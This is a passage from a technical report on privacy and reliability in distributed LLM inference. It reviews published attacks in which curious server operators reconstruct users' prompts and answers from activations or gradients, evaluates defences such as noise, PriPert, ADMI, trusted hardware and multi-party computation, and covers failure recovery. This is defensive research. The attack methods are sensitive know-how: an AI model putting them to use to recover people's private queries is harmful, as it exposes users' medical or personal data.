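$$h_i = g(t_i) + \epsilon(t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where the part that depends on the current token $t_i$ is much larger than the part that depends on the earlier ones. All activations for "which" therefore lie close together, wherever the word occurs. This makes it possible to identify each token separately with a small classifier of six layers. Long prompts are no harder than short ones, and a mistake at one word does not lead to mistakes at the next.

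They tested three levels of resources:

1. With unlimited queries and text of the same kind as the victim's, the attacker trains the classifier on about 200 examples of each token. Accuracy was above 90 per cent at every layer tested. On GPT-2, it was 99.7 per cent after one layer and still 94.1 per cent after all 36.

2. With unlimited queries but text of a different kind, the classifier meets tokens it has never seen. One trained on Wikipedia recovered 98 per cent of tokens from other Wikipedia text but only 61 per cent from a set of questions, a quarter of whose tokens were missing from the training text. The attacker fills the gap by sending random sequences that end in each missing token, 256 for each.

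3. With few queries and no text at all, the attacker sends random sequences that contain each token of the vocabulary as little as once. It labels the victim's activations that lie clearly closest to one of its own examples, trains a classifier on the enlarged set and labels some more. A language model then fills the remaining gaps with the most plausible of the five nearest candidates.

The table shows the share of tokens recovered with the more limited resources. The column for unlimited queries is based on prompts with inserted personal details, and the other two columns are based on Wikipedia text.

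| Model | Layers before the attacker | Unlimited queries, different text | No text, each token sent once | No text, each token sent 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 17 | 84.4% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 32 (all) | 80.7% | 13.9% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 92.1% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9 | 89.5% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 16 (all) | 81.1% | 12.7% | 33.4% |

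Luo and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they summarise accuracy as more than 90 per cent for the two attackers with unlimited queries and typically more than 50 per cent for the one with few. With unfamiliar text, accuracy dropped to between 81 and 86 per cent after the last layer of all four models. The attacker with few queries exceeded 50 per cent in 44 of 48 tests on Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2 at early and middle layers, but in none of the 24 tests after the last layer.

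An attacker who recovers only half the tokens in a prompt can still learn what it is about. In one example with about 53 per cent accuracy, the attack turned "Slavs" into "Slaves" but still revealed that the question was about the national anthem of Yugoslavia. Luo and colleagues consider 40 per cent accuracy sufficient to identify a prompt's main concepts.

The attacks are also cheap. Sending each of Phi-3.5's 32,064 tokens once would cost four cents at what Google then charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The most expensive attack needs 73 million tokens, or about 91 dollars. A volunteer swarm does not charge for queries, though sending 73 million tokens through it would take time.

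### Recovering prompts with the weights

In a swarm that runs an open model, anyone can download the weights of the earlier layers. Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, assumes an honest-but-curious server that has these weights. The attack starts with random embeddings for the whole prompt and adjusts them all together over 2,000 steps to make the activations they produce match those the server received. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest embedding of a real token.

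The user's device ran the first five blocks (roughly what this report calls layers) and sent the result to the server. Fan and Wang tested ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion weights. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, which contains medical conversations averaging 112.

On the largest model, Qwen3-30B, 99.9 per cent of the tokens in the reconstructed medical texts were correct (precision), and the attack found 99.5 per cent of the original tokens (recall). The attack did worst on Falcon3-1B, with precision still above 95 per cent and recall about 92 per cent. Larger models tended to leak slightly more, which is a problem for split inference because they are the models people need to split.

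The evidence for ActInv, Fan and Wang's attack, is its measured accuracy rather than the theorem about distinct activations. Fan and Wang argue that the theorem guarantees exact recovery under ideal conditions, but it covers only prompts made of real tokens. ActInv searches all possible lists of numbers, and two of those could lead to the same activation. The search can also stop at a guess that is better than nearby guesses but not the best overall.

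Their explanation of that accuracy also has problems. They calculate how much a small error in each layer's output should grow when an attacker works back to the input, and find low values for the model's nonlinear functions. But if a step multiplies its input by 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the output corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the input, while their formula gives a limit of about 0.001. They also predicted that removing a layer with a high value would make the attack more accurate, which implies a positive correlation, but the correlations they report are negative, between −0.59 and −0.81.

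Fan and Wang also compared ActInv with four earlier attacks on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. ActInv scored 99.5 per cent, averaged over precision and recall, against 98.5 for PIA, 88.3 for TBS and 43.1 for the classifier of Luo and colleagues. The last figure is far below the results of over 90 per cent that Luo and colleagues report for their own attack. They used different models and texts, and a trained classifier depends heavily on how much data it gets, so the gap probably reflects the method's sensitivity to its training rather than a flaw in either experiment. SipIt was as accurate as ActInv and took about six times as long, but Fan and Wang cut the prompts for this test to a tenth of their length, or about four tokens each.

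ActInv takes an estimated 20 to 40 seconds to recover a 100-token prompt on one consumer graphics card. But in the comparison on Qwen3-8B, it took 7.2 minutes per prompt, even though those prompts averaged only 36 tokens. Neither delay prevents a curious operator from using the attack, because it can store the activations and decode them later.

### Answers leak as well as prompts

In Petals, the last server can use the public weights to convert its output into token scores, just as the client does. If the client always picks the highest-scoring token, the server can work out each token of the answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, it can work out only how likely each token was.

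A user can avoid this by running both the first and the last layers locally, as in SwarmLLM's optional mode. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) tested how much this layout hides in *From Prompts to Responses*. The user ran the first four and the last four layers, which were fine-tuned on private data, and a server ran the rest. The server had the public version of the user's layers but not the fine-tuned one. Their attack, PIDI, has three steps.

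1. The server runs the original final layers on the activations it has sent back to the user. Fine-tuning usually changes these layers only a little, so the result is a rough draft of the answer.
2. For the prompt, the server trains a small decoder on 50 examples of similar text and gets a second rough draft.
3. The server then refines both drafts together. This is possible because each generated token goes back through the user's first layers, so the activations from those layers cover the answer too. The server adjusts the embeddings of 50 tokens at a time until they reproduce the activations it received, and finally adjusts the whole text once more.

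Gu and colleagues measured success with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, where 1 is a perfect match. Across three models and three sets of financial, medical and general questions, prompts scored between 0.84 and 1.00 and answers between 0.66 and 0.98. The rough draft from the first step alone scored between 0.47 and 0.86 on the answers.

Keeping more layers on the user's device protected answers less than prompts. When the user of a 3-billion-weight Llama model kept six layers at each end instead of three, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.62 for prompts but only from 0.95 to 0.83 for answers. With six layers at each end, the user's device was already running 12 of the model's 28 layers.

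### The same text with and without gradients

Split training sends activations forward too, but the server also sends a gradient back for each one. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much the gradients add to an attack. They fine-tuned ten copies of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and split them after the third or sixth of their 12 layers. On each copy, they attacked the same 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, once with the gradients and once without.

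Both versions of the attack consider 32 candidate tokens at each position and keep the two best partial texts. Without gradients, all the candidates come from a linear decoder that the attacker has fitted to 32 public documents. With gradients, half of them come from the gradient at the previous position, which carries information about the next token because the model is trained to predict it.

| Split after | Attacker's copy of the first layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, with gradients |
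|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| Layer 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| Layer 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| Layer 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

In the main test, which used the public layers and a split after layer six, the gradients raised accuracy per token by about three percentage points, from 94.20 to 97.38 per cent, and nearly tripled the number of passages recovered without error. If errors were independent, the share of passages without error would rise by a similar factor, from about 15 per cent ($0.942^{32}$) to about 43 per cent.

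The gain comes from the gradients. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradients of a different passage, it recovered 93.9 per cent of the tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradients. With gradients alone, the attacker recovered only 50 per cent.

Training leaked more than inference in this test, but inference alone exposed about 30 of every 32 tokens. Two wrong tokens do little to protect a diagnosis or a name elsewhere in the passage. The result does not show that federated learning leaks more than split inference, because the gradients here relate to the activation of each token, whereas a federated client sends one gradient for the model's weights, summed over many examples.

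GPT-2 is very small by current standards and the passages were short, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger systems. Longer text does not seem to be safer, though. In a separate test with only the linear decoder, recovery at inference time was 82.5 per cent for Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens and 90.2 per cent for passages of 128.

Recovery varied widely with the type of text. In another test with the linear decoder, Politis and Pappas recovered 63 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia text, 65 per cent in computer code and 100 per cent in clinical notes. Always guessing the most common token would have scored 3, 20 and 6 per cent respectively. The clinical notes were artificial and followed fixed templates, so the perfect score does not apply to real patient records. Text that follows a standard form, such as an insurance claim, may still be easier to recover than free prose.

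### What depth, missing numbers and mixed-up order hide

In all these experiments, activations from deeper layers revealed less about the query. Luo and colleagues found that the clusters of activations for different tokens spread out and begin to overlap as the text passes through the model. Politis and Pappas found that when the client compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, recovery fell from 67 per cent after layer two to 19 per cent after layer 11.

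It is less clear how much depth protects the prompt in a large model. Luo and colleagues expect models with more layers to be at least as exposed, because each layer then changes the activation less. They saw the same clusters in a Llama model with 80 layers, but the deepest model they attacked had 36. If eight machines each run 12 layers of a 96-layer model, the second machine receives the output of layer 12 and the eighth receives the output of layer 84. The machines near the end might learn less about the prompt, but the first few would still see activations from early layers, and the last one produces the answer.

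Leaving out part of the activation hides little of the query. Fan and Wang set the smallest numbers in each activation to zero before the client sent it. The table shows the share of AlpacaEval tokens that ActInv still recovered.

| Share of numbers set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| 70% | 61.1% | 81.6% |
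| 90% | 22.6% | 25.5% |

The attack on Falcon3-1B was almost as accurate with half the activation values missing as with all of them present. With 90 per cent missing, the attack largely failed, but the model's answers also got worse. In one example from Fan and Wang, the model answered a question about why people enjoy being scared with remarks on chance and randomness.

Setting activation values to zero protects a query better when the user's device also runs more of the model's blocks. With half the values set to zero on Qwen3-0.6B, recall of the words in AlpacaEval queries fell from 98.9 per cent when the device ran two blocks to 69.8 per cent when it ran seven, which is still enough to understand most questions.

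A client could also shuffle the tokens, but an attacker could still recover most of the words because each activation depends mainly on its own token. The words "HIV", "test" and "positive" reveal a lot in any order. A stage of a language model also needs the token order to compute the right answer, because it relates each token only to earlier ones, so the client cannot hide the order from it.

Luo and colleagues suggest mixing whole prompts instead. A coordinator would collect prompts of equal length from several users and send them together in random order, so that an attacker could not match its own test prompts to the activations they produce. This would make a classifier harder to train, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate the matching activations itself. The coordinator also has to wait for enough prompts, which rules the method out for live chat.

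### Images

Images are harder to recover exactly than text. An attacker who gets close to the right embedding can remove the remaining error by choosing the token with the nearest embedding, but a pixel can have any of many similar values, so an approximate value is hard to correct. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier attacks worked only on shallow networks and on images of about 64 by 64 pixels, so depth did protect images in those experiments.

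Qiu and colleagues tried to overcome this with StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures from lists of random numbers. Their attacker trains the generator on public pictures of the same kind as the victim's, such as faces, and then searches for the list of numbers whose picture produces the activation it received. Next it adjusts the generator's internal blocks, starting with those that control the overall composition and moving on to those that control fine detail. At each block it limits how far the values can change, since large changes produce unrealistic pictures.

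They report that this attack recovered images far better than earlier ones, especially at high resolution and from deeper networks. They also describe a version for attackers without the weights, which tries many variations and keeps those that bring the activation closer to the observed one. Depth therefore seems to protect images less than the earlier attacks suggested.

A realistic reconstruction may be inaccurate. A generator trained on faces produces a convincing face even if the activation no longer encodes the shape of the nose. The attacker may be unable to tell which features came from the victim's photograph and which the generator supplied.

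Shuffling the order is more practical for images than for text. Many image models cut a picture into patches, add a position marker to each, and then process the patches in a way that does not depend on their order. A client could therefore send the patches in random order and get the same answer. But the activations would contain traces of both the patches and their position markers, so an attacker might be able to reassemble the picture.

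## Protecting a single query during inference

Secure aggregation and differentially private training both hide one person's contribution among many others'. A query has only one contributor, so a user who sends it through strangers' machines needs other protection. The user's device can perturb the activations it sends or run more of the model locally. The remote machines can use secure hardware or compute on data they cannot read.

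### Why the training defences do not cover a query

In secure aggregation, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, whereas a stage in an inference chain needs the activation for each individual query. If the activations of three users start with the values 4, 7 and 9, a stage that received only their sum, 20, could not compute the correct result for any of the three queries.

A client could mask its own activation and correct the result afterwards, but this works only for linear steps. If a stage multiplies by 3, the client can hide a 4 by adding 10 and sending 14. It gets back 42 and subtracts 3 × 10 to get the correct result, 12. The method fails if the stage applies ReLU. The client hides −4 by adding 10 and sending 6, gets back 6, and subtracts 10, which gives −4 instead of the correct 0.

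Differentially private training limits what a finished model reveals about its training records. It does not protect a question that a patient types later, because that question is not a training record and the activations still contain information about it. Applying the same guarantee to the query would make the answers useless, since any given answer would have to be almost equally likely whatever the user had asked.

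Noise also distorts a single activation far more than it distorts an average of many updates. Suppose a server adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the sum of 1,000 clipped updates. The average is then off by about 5 / 1,000 = 0.005. If a client adds the same noise to a single activation value of 4, the next stage typically receives something between −1 and 9, with no other contributions to average out the noise. The client could send the activation 1,000 times with fresh noise and average the results, but the stage could also average the 1,000 noisy copies and recover the activation to within about 0.16.

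This noise distorts a whole activation more than a single value. In a model the size of GPT-3, an activation consists of 12,288 numbers. If the client clipped the activation to a length of 5 and added this noise to every number, the noise would be about 111 times as long as the activation.

### Random noise on the user's device

Adding less noise gives weaker protection but may leave the answer usable. Split-and-Denoise (Mai et al., 2024) adds calibrated noise to the embeddings before they leave the user's device, then tries to remove its effect from the output. Huang and colleagues also recommend calibrated noise, among other steps, for deploying split models.

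Perturbing the activation once protects the query along the whole chain, even if the stages collude, because every later stage works from the perturbed activation. It does not hide the answer from the last stage.

Fan and Wang measured how noise affects both token recovery and answer quality. They added noise after the first five blocks, ran their ActInv attack on the questions from AlpacaEval, and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The table gives the share of tokens recovered and the average grade. It also includes two defences that set activation values to zero, one of which is their own, PriPert.

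| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B, recovered | Qwen3-0.6B, grade | Falcon3-1B, recovered | Falcon3-1B, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 0.0001 | 98.5% | 3.16 | 92.7% | 2.47 |
| Noise, level 0.1 | 86.8% | 2.64 | 93.1% | 1.98 |
| Noise, level 1 | 2.9% | 0.54 | 68.0% | 0.53 |
| Smallest 50% of values set to zero | 85.5% | 2.36 | 91.0% | 0.89 |
| Smallest 90% of values set to zero | 22.6% | 1.62 | 25.5% | 0.53 |
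| PriPert, 50% of values set to zero | 30.7% | 2.92 | 45.8% | 1.19 |
| PriPert, 90% of values set to zero | 2.4% | 2.34 | 3.6% | 0.48 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, none of the noise levels tested gave both privacy and good answers. Fan and Wang tested no levels between 0.1 and 1, so a better compromise may exist for this model. A better compromise seems unlikely for Falcon3-1B, where the strongest noise ruined the answers and still left two-thirds of the tokens readable. Fan and Wang give no grades for the models without a defence, but those grades are probably close to the ones under the weakest noise.

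Noise levels are hard to compare between models because their activations have different scales. Politis and Pappas added noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the activations of a small GPT-2. This reduced token recovery from 77–90 per cent to 21–55 per cent, depending on the type and length of the text.

A client can also replace words before the text enters the model. Gu and colleagues tested SanText, which swaps words for similar ones, against their PIDI attack. The attack still scored between 0.73 and 0.90 on BLEU, compared with 0.80 to 0.99 without a defence. With SanText, one model's answers to financial questions fell from 0.56 to 0.39 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a reference answer. Noise designed for differential privacy damaged those answers less, but the attack still scored between 0.32 and 0.85 across all the tests.

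### Targeted perturbation

PriPert perturbs the parts of the activation where a small change misleads the attacker most. Suppose the layers on the user's device turn an embedding $(a, b)$ into $(10a,\, 0.1b)$. An error of 0.1 in the first output shifts the attacker's estimate of $a$ by 0.01, while the same error in the second output shifts the estimate of $b$ by 1.

PriPert estimates these effects for all the layers on the device together. The version that worked best then sets a fixed share of the activation's values to zero, choosing them by their effect on a reconstruction instead of their size. With half the values removed this way, Qwen3-0.6B leaked about a third as many tokens as with the smallest half removed, and its answers were better.

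PriPert protects the query only partially. When it removed half the values on the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the attack still recovered 41 per cent of the tokens. The answers' average grade for accuracy and completeness was 2.73, compared with 3.75 when PriPert removed a tenth. On Falcon3-1B, the answers were poor even at the middle setting.

PriPert takes the client about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a fast consumer graphics card, compared with about one second for random noise. At 4.4 ms per token, it adds little to the 320 ms in the earlier eight-stage chain example, though a phone would need longer. Fan and Wang estimate that protecting only names and rare terms would reduce the time to 1.16 seconds, but the rest of the prompt would then stay exposed.

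PriPert is less certain to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already adapts to the defence because it compares activations by cosine similarity, which they describe as insensitive to zeros, but zeroing a value can lower the cosine. If the true activation is (3, 4) and the client sends (3, 0), the true input has a cosine of only 0.6 with what the server received, while a wrong input that produces (3, 0) scores 1. An attacker who ignored the zeroed position would compare 3 with 3 and find that the true input fits exactly. Real activations still have hundreds of values left after the client removes half of them, so this comparison could identify many more tokens than ActInv did.

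### Compression and learned obfuscation

Compression means sending fewer numbers per token, in the hope that the discarded ones contain the private details. Politis and Pappas tested two compressors on GPT-2. The first kept the combinations of numbers that vary most. The second added a small correction to the first, trained to defeat programs that try to read the tokens. After layer six, an attacker who knew the compressor recovered 51 per cent of the tokens from the first and 52 per cent from the second, so the extra training did not help.

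Gu and colleagues propose ADMI, a defence that changes the model itself. It applies when the user's device runs the first and last layers and a server runs the rest.

1. The device trains its own layers while the server's layers stay fixed, and sends the server no gradients. A penalty pushes the output of the device's last layers away from that of the public version, so that the server cannot use the public version to read the answer.
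2. Both sides then train the whole model together. A small network after the device's first layers compresses each activation and adds random noise, and a second penalty reduces how much the result reveals about the prompt.
3. An adapter on the device passes undisturbed information from the first layers directly to the last ones. This makes up for some of what the noise destroys, and the server never sees it.

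ADMI reduced the PIDI attack's score from between 0.80 and 0.99 to between 0.004 and 0.27. The METEOR score of the answers fell by at most 8 per cent on financial questions. On general questions, it fell by 30 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but rose for the 8-billion-parameter one. Also on general questions, a simpler method that only penalises information about the prompt leaked less than ADMI on two of the three models, although Gu and colleagues say that ADMI leaked the least of all the defences they compared.

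These are the best results for any defence that only alters a model and its activations, but they come from a favourable setting. The server has to take part in training. A hospital could arrange this with one cloud provider, but a public swarm could not do it for each user because its stages serve everybody with the same weights. PIDI also relies on the device's layers staying close to the public ones, and ADMI's training deliberately moves the last layers away from them. An attacker who obtained some texts and their protected activations could train a decoder on those pairs instead.

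### Mixing in decoys

In a method that Politis and Pappas call secret mixup, the client mixes three parts of each true activation with one part of a decoy, which is an activation from an earlier batch. The server does not know which decoy the client used.

A toy model from the previous section shows why this hides so little. It turned the embedding of "dog" into (1, −1) and that of "cat" into (1, 1). Mixing three parts "dog" with one part "cat" gives (1, −0.5), from which an attacker can calculate the embedding (0.25, 0.75). The nearest word is still "dog", whose embedding is (0, 1).

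In the experiment, attackers recovered at most 1.48 per cent of the 32-token passages without error, compared with 14 to 66 per cent in the main undefended tests. They still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of the tokens, so a typical passage had three to five errors. They also recovered 48 to 66 per cent of names and at least 94 per cent of numbers. Mixing in decoys raised the model's perplexity by 27 to 32 per cent. An increase from 20 to 26, for example, means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens instead of 20.

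Politis and Pappas also tested a defence against false results, in which three copies of the server's layers process the same activation and the client takes the median of their outputs. Token recovery stayed within two-thirds of a percentage point of the undefended rate, as expected, because the client still sends the activation unchanged.

### More layers on the user's device

Michael Cunningham describes a working two-party system in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. The user's graphics card runs the first two and last two layers of a Mistral model, and a cloud server runs the rest. An attacker without the weights of the user's layers recovered about 59 per cent of the tokens with two layers before the split, 44 per cent with four, 45 per cent with six and 35 per cent with eight.

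Those figures depend more on the attacker than on the protection. Cunningham's decoder learned from only about 880 examples and treated each position separately, and its accuracy varied by about ten percentage points between runs. Fan and Wang recovered nearly everything after five blocks on most models when they had the weights. Cunningham therefore assumes that the user fine-tunes the local layers and keeps them secret, but the PIDI attack succeeded against fine-tuned layers by using the public versions of those layers.

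Each extra local layer adds about 3 ms per token, and the user needs enough memory to hold it. Cunningham offsets part of this delay with lookahead decoding, a form of speculative decoding. The client guesses the next few tokens from word sequences that came up in earlier steps and sends the activations for all its guesses in one message. When the results return, it keeps the guesses that match what the model would have produced. In Cunningham's tests, the text was identical to the output of ordinary decoding.

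With a round trip of about 78 ms, lookahead decoding raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second on the 7-billion-weight model. Each round trip produced 1.21 tokens on average. The saving of about 13 ms per token is enough time to run roughly four more layers locally. The gain was larger for computer code, where guesses succeed more often, and disappeared for creative writing.

The user's card could run the whole 7-billion-weight model alone at about 39 tokens a second, four times as fast as in the experiment and with complete privacy. The experiment shows that the method works over the internet, but a user would need it only for a model too large for their own card. For a model with 70 billion weights, Cunningham estimates eight or nine tokens a second.

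### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending a query, the client asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program and the model it has loaded. The attestation also guards against an operator who secretly uses a different model. The user must trust the chip's maker instead of the machine's operator. Running the model in the protected area does not change its answer.

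The model has to be checked only once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that this check takes 58 to 65 seconds for three models with seven to nine billion weights, and that a query afterwards takes 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. A swarm that assembles a new chain for every query would have to check its machines in advance.

Protected areas are slower than ordinary graphics cards, by a factor of two to three according to Cunningham, who did not measure the difference. *SecureInfer* (2025) runs only the sensitive parts of the model in the protected area and the rest on an ordinary graphics card, and reports delays close to those of the card alone. The privacy of such a design depends on what data it sends to the card, because the card's owner could try to recover text from any unmasked activation. Politis and Pappas also list timing, message sizes and data left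 behind in a graphics card's memory as possible leaks.

Volunteers are unlikely to have suitable hardware, so this method fits rented servers better than an open swarm.

### Calculating on hidden numbers

In secure multi-party computation, several servers calculate together without any of them seeing the query. The client splits each value into random-looking parts, as in the scheme with two organisations for federated updates. For example, it might split 9 into 52 and −43 and send one part to each of two servers. If both servers multiply their part by 3, they return 156 and −129, which the client adds to get 27, or 3 × 9. The user again has to trust the servers not to pool their parts.

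The scheme of Schlegel and colleagues uses a related method for linear calculations. It splits the data into parts so that any $k$ of them can be used to recover it, while fewer reveal nothing. The protection depends on how the client distributes the parts. With $k = 3$, two colluding servers learn nothing if each holds one part, but they can recover all the data if each holds two.

Nonlinear steps are difficult here too. If each server applies ReLU to its own part, 52 and −43 become 52 and 0, which no longer add up to 9. The servers have to exchange more messages to calculate the right result without revealing their parts. A language model has nonlinear steps in every layer.

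*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a model with seven billion weights under multi-party computation. PUMA uses three servers that follow the protocol and takes about five minutes per token, so an answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. That is more than 10,000 times as long as Cunningham's graphics card took for a model of the same size, although the hardware differed. Cunningham's table puts the slowdown from multi-party computation at 8 to 50 times, which is far too low for PUMA.

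Newer systems are faster, but most tests still use much smaller models. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, which analyses text but does not generate it, on two recent workstation cards and was 25.7 per cent faster than the previous best system of its kind. Someone must prepare new keys in advance for each run. Even tiny networks are slow under this kind of protection. In tests on ordinary processors, *Federated Inference* (2026) recorded times of 72 ms to 4.6 seconds with two parties and 158 ms to 21 seconds with four, excluding network delay.

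Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data while the client keeps the key, so the client does not have to trust two operators not to collude. Cunningham quotes a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times. If that range applied to his 7-billion-parameter model, each token would take between 2.6 and 26 seconds, but this is an extrapolation.

| Method | Hides the query from | Effect on answers | Delay |
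|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | All remote stages, if strong enough | Severe at protective levels | About 1 ms per token on the client |
| PriPert | All remote stages, in part | Moderate to severe | About 4 ms per token on the client |
| ADMI | A server without the user's fine-tuned layers | From slightly better to 30% worse | Joint training, plus extra computation per query |
| More local layers | Mainly attackers without the weights | None | About 3 ms per layer and token |
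| Trusted hardware | The machine's operator | None | Two to three times slower (quoted) |
| Multi-party computation | Servers that do not collude | Small, from approximations | About 5 minutes per token for PUMA |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server | Small, from approximations | 100 to 1,000 times slower (quoted) |

Only the first five are fast enough for a live conversation with a large model. Of those, only trusted hardware hides the whole query without relying on the attacker's ignorance.

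### How to test a defence

When an attack recovers little text, either the defence works or the attack is weak. Testers can tell which by running the same attack on the same texts without the defence. In Fan and Wang's comparison on Qwen3-8B, the classifier attack of Luo and colleagues scored only 43 per cent without a defence and 2 per cent with PriPert. Another attack, PIA, scored 98 per cent without a defence and 46 per cent with PriPert. A tester who used only the classifier would have concluded that PriPert hides almost everything.

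Politis and Pappas turn this comparison into a rule. A defence passes only if the strongest attack does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common token, and the same kind of attack succeeded without the defence. They also require at least three training runs. Because the rule uses the upper end of each result's margin of error, a good defence can fail a small test. In one set of tests with 768 tokens each, even an attacker who was only guessing would have exceeded the one-point limit.

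Testers should also assume that the attacker knows the defence, since anyone who joins a public swarm can study the client software. An attacker can then run its own prompts through the defence and train a classifier on the disturbed activations, whereas Luo and colleagues trained theirs on undisturbed ones. Testers should treat only secrets that the client never shares, such as the noise drawn for each query, as unknown to the attacker.

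One of Politis and Pappas's experiments shows that testing a defence against an attacker who does not know how it works can be misleading. They compressed each GPT-2 activation to 64 numbers with a fixed random formula. An attacker who did not know the formula recovered less than 1 per cent of the tokens, compared with over 81 per cent without the defence. Attackers who knew the method recovered far more from the other two compressors they tested. The random formula also largely prevented the model from learning. The model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about 1,700 to 2,300 equally likely tokens, instead of about 80.

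A test must also cover every message the attacker can see. In a separate audit of a split-training system that used decoys, Politis and Pappas found that the activations had passed a privacy check, but the gradients the server sent back to the client revealed which of 4,096 frames were real, without a single error. Split inference has no gradients, but the server still sees its own output, which can reveal the answer.

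Privacy and answer quality should be reported separately. Gu and colleagues combine them into one score, whose best possible value is 1. ADMI scored 0.956 in the test where it lowered answer quality by 30 per cent. This loss hardly affected the total because the METEOR score, which measures answer quality, was already low and fell only from 0.22 to 0.155.

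## Delay, dropout and interception in a live service

One slow or disconnected machine can make a chain of devices fail the user, even if the chain keeps the query private and computes every activation correctly. People outside the chain can also interfere if they control part of the network between the machines.

### Late clients and late stages

A federated server can plan for missing clients. If it needs 100 updates, it can invite 130 clients, start the next round once the first 100 have replied and ignore the rest. This favours fast clients, so if 13 of the 130 are malicious and all reply quickly, they supply 13 per cent of the updates instead of 10. Robust aggregation can tolerate a share of that size.

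A chain cannot skip a late stage, because stage 6 has nothing to compute until stage 5 sends its output. If one in 1,000 stage computations fails, 80 per cent of 200-token answers from a chain of eight stages are interrupted at least once, and each machine that fails loses its part of the key-value cache.

Borzunov and colleagues compared three ways to deal with this. The client can restart the answer, recompute all earlier tokens at every step instead of using caches, or replay stored inputs to a replacement server, which is the Petals method. The table shows tokens per second for a model with 7.1 billion weights split into four stages.

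| Method | 128 tokens, no failures | 128 tokens, 1 in 1,000 fails | 1,024 tokens, no failures | 1,024 tokens, 1 in 1,000 fails | 1,024 tokens, 1 in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 17.1 | 12 | 15.5 | 0.48 | Not finished after an hour |
| No caches | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 11.4 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Restarting after a failure works for short answers on reliable machines. With 1,024 tokens and a failure rate of one in 1,000, an attempt has a 1.7 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. The Petals method is slower when nothing fails, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to less mature software, but it handles failures far better. They ran all four stages on one computer and simulated the failures, so their figures exclude internet delays. For a model the size of GPT-3, sending one stage's stored inputs for 300 tokens to a replacement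 over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 0.6 seconds, and the replacement would then have to process them.

Petals can also fine-tune models, and failures are easier to handle during fine-tuning. The servers keep no caches between training requests, so the client repeats the request that failed.

Recovery requires another server with the same layers. Petals servers regularly announce which layers they hold and how fast they are, and they switch to other layers if that would make the whole swarm noticeably faster. This switching replaces missing layers when many servers leave at once, but a user whose answer is half finished has to wait for it.

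### Recovery in data centres

Most measurements of recovery come from data centres, where machines are more reliable and networks faster. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes how, in an ordinary deployment, one worker's crash makes every worker, including the healthy ones, restart and discard its cache. If the crash occurs at layer 40 while the model is producing its 150th token, the workers must reprocess the prompt and the 149 finished tokens, then repeat the first 40 layers for the current token.

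Tarragon is designed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Some workers hold the caches, while others run only the sub-networks and lose no cached data if they crash. In a chain like that of Petals, every stage has a cache, so any crash loses cached data.

Engineers disagree on what to protect against machine failures. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) cites recovery times of up to ten minutes, during which the part of the service that depends on the failed machine is unresponsive. KevlarFlow copies caches to other machines in the background, so one of them can continue an interrupted answer almost immediately. *LUMEN* (2026) also saves caches, and adapts how it does so to each machine's load. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that losing a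 cache matters less than losing a copy of the model, because a prefill can usually rebuild the cache within seconds, whereas replacing the copy takes minutes. On this view, spare capacity is more important than saved caches.

Saving caches also has drawbacks. In tests for *R2CC* (2025), the existing system DéjàVu, which copies each cache to a neighbouring machine, still had a penalty of 14 to 33 per cent after a failure. *FailSafe* (2025) reports recovery 183 times as fast as with standard methods, but for graphics cards that share the work within each layer over very fast connections, an arrangement that could not work for strangers' machines on the internet.

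For a swarm, storing each stage's inputs on the client seems better than copying caches between volunteers. For each token, a stage with 12 layers caches 24 lists of numbers, a key and a value for each layer, but receives only one list as input, so the client's copy is one twenty-fourth the size of the cache. Copying caches would also give more strangers data derived from the query.

### Deliberate delay

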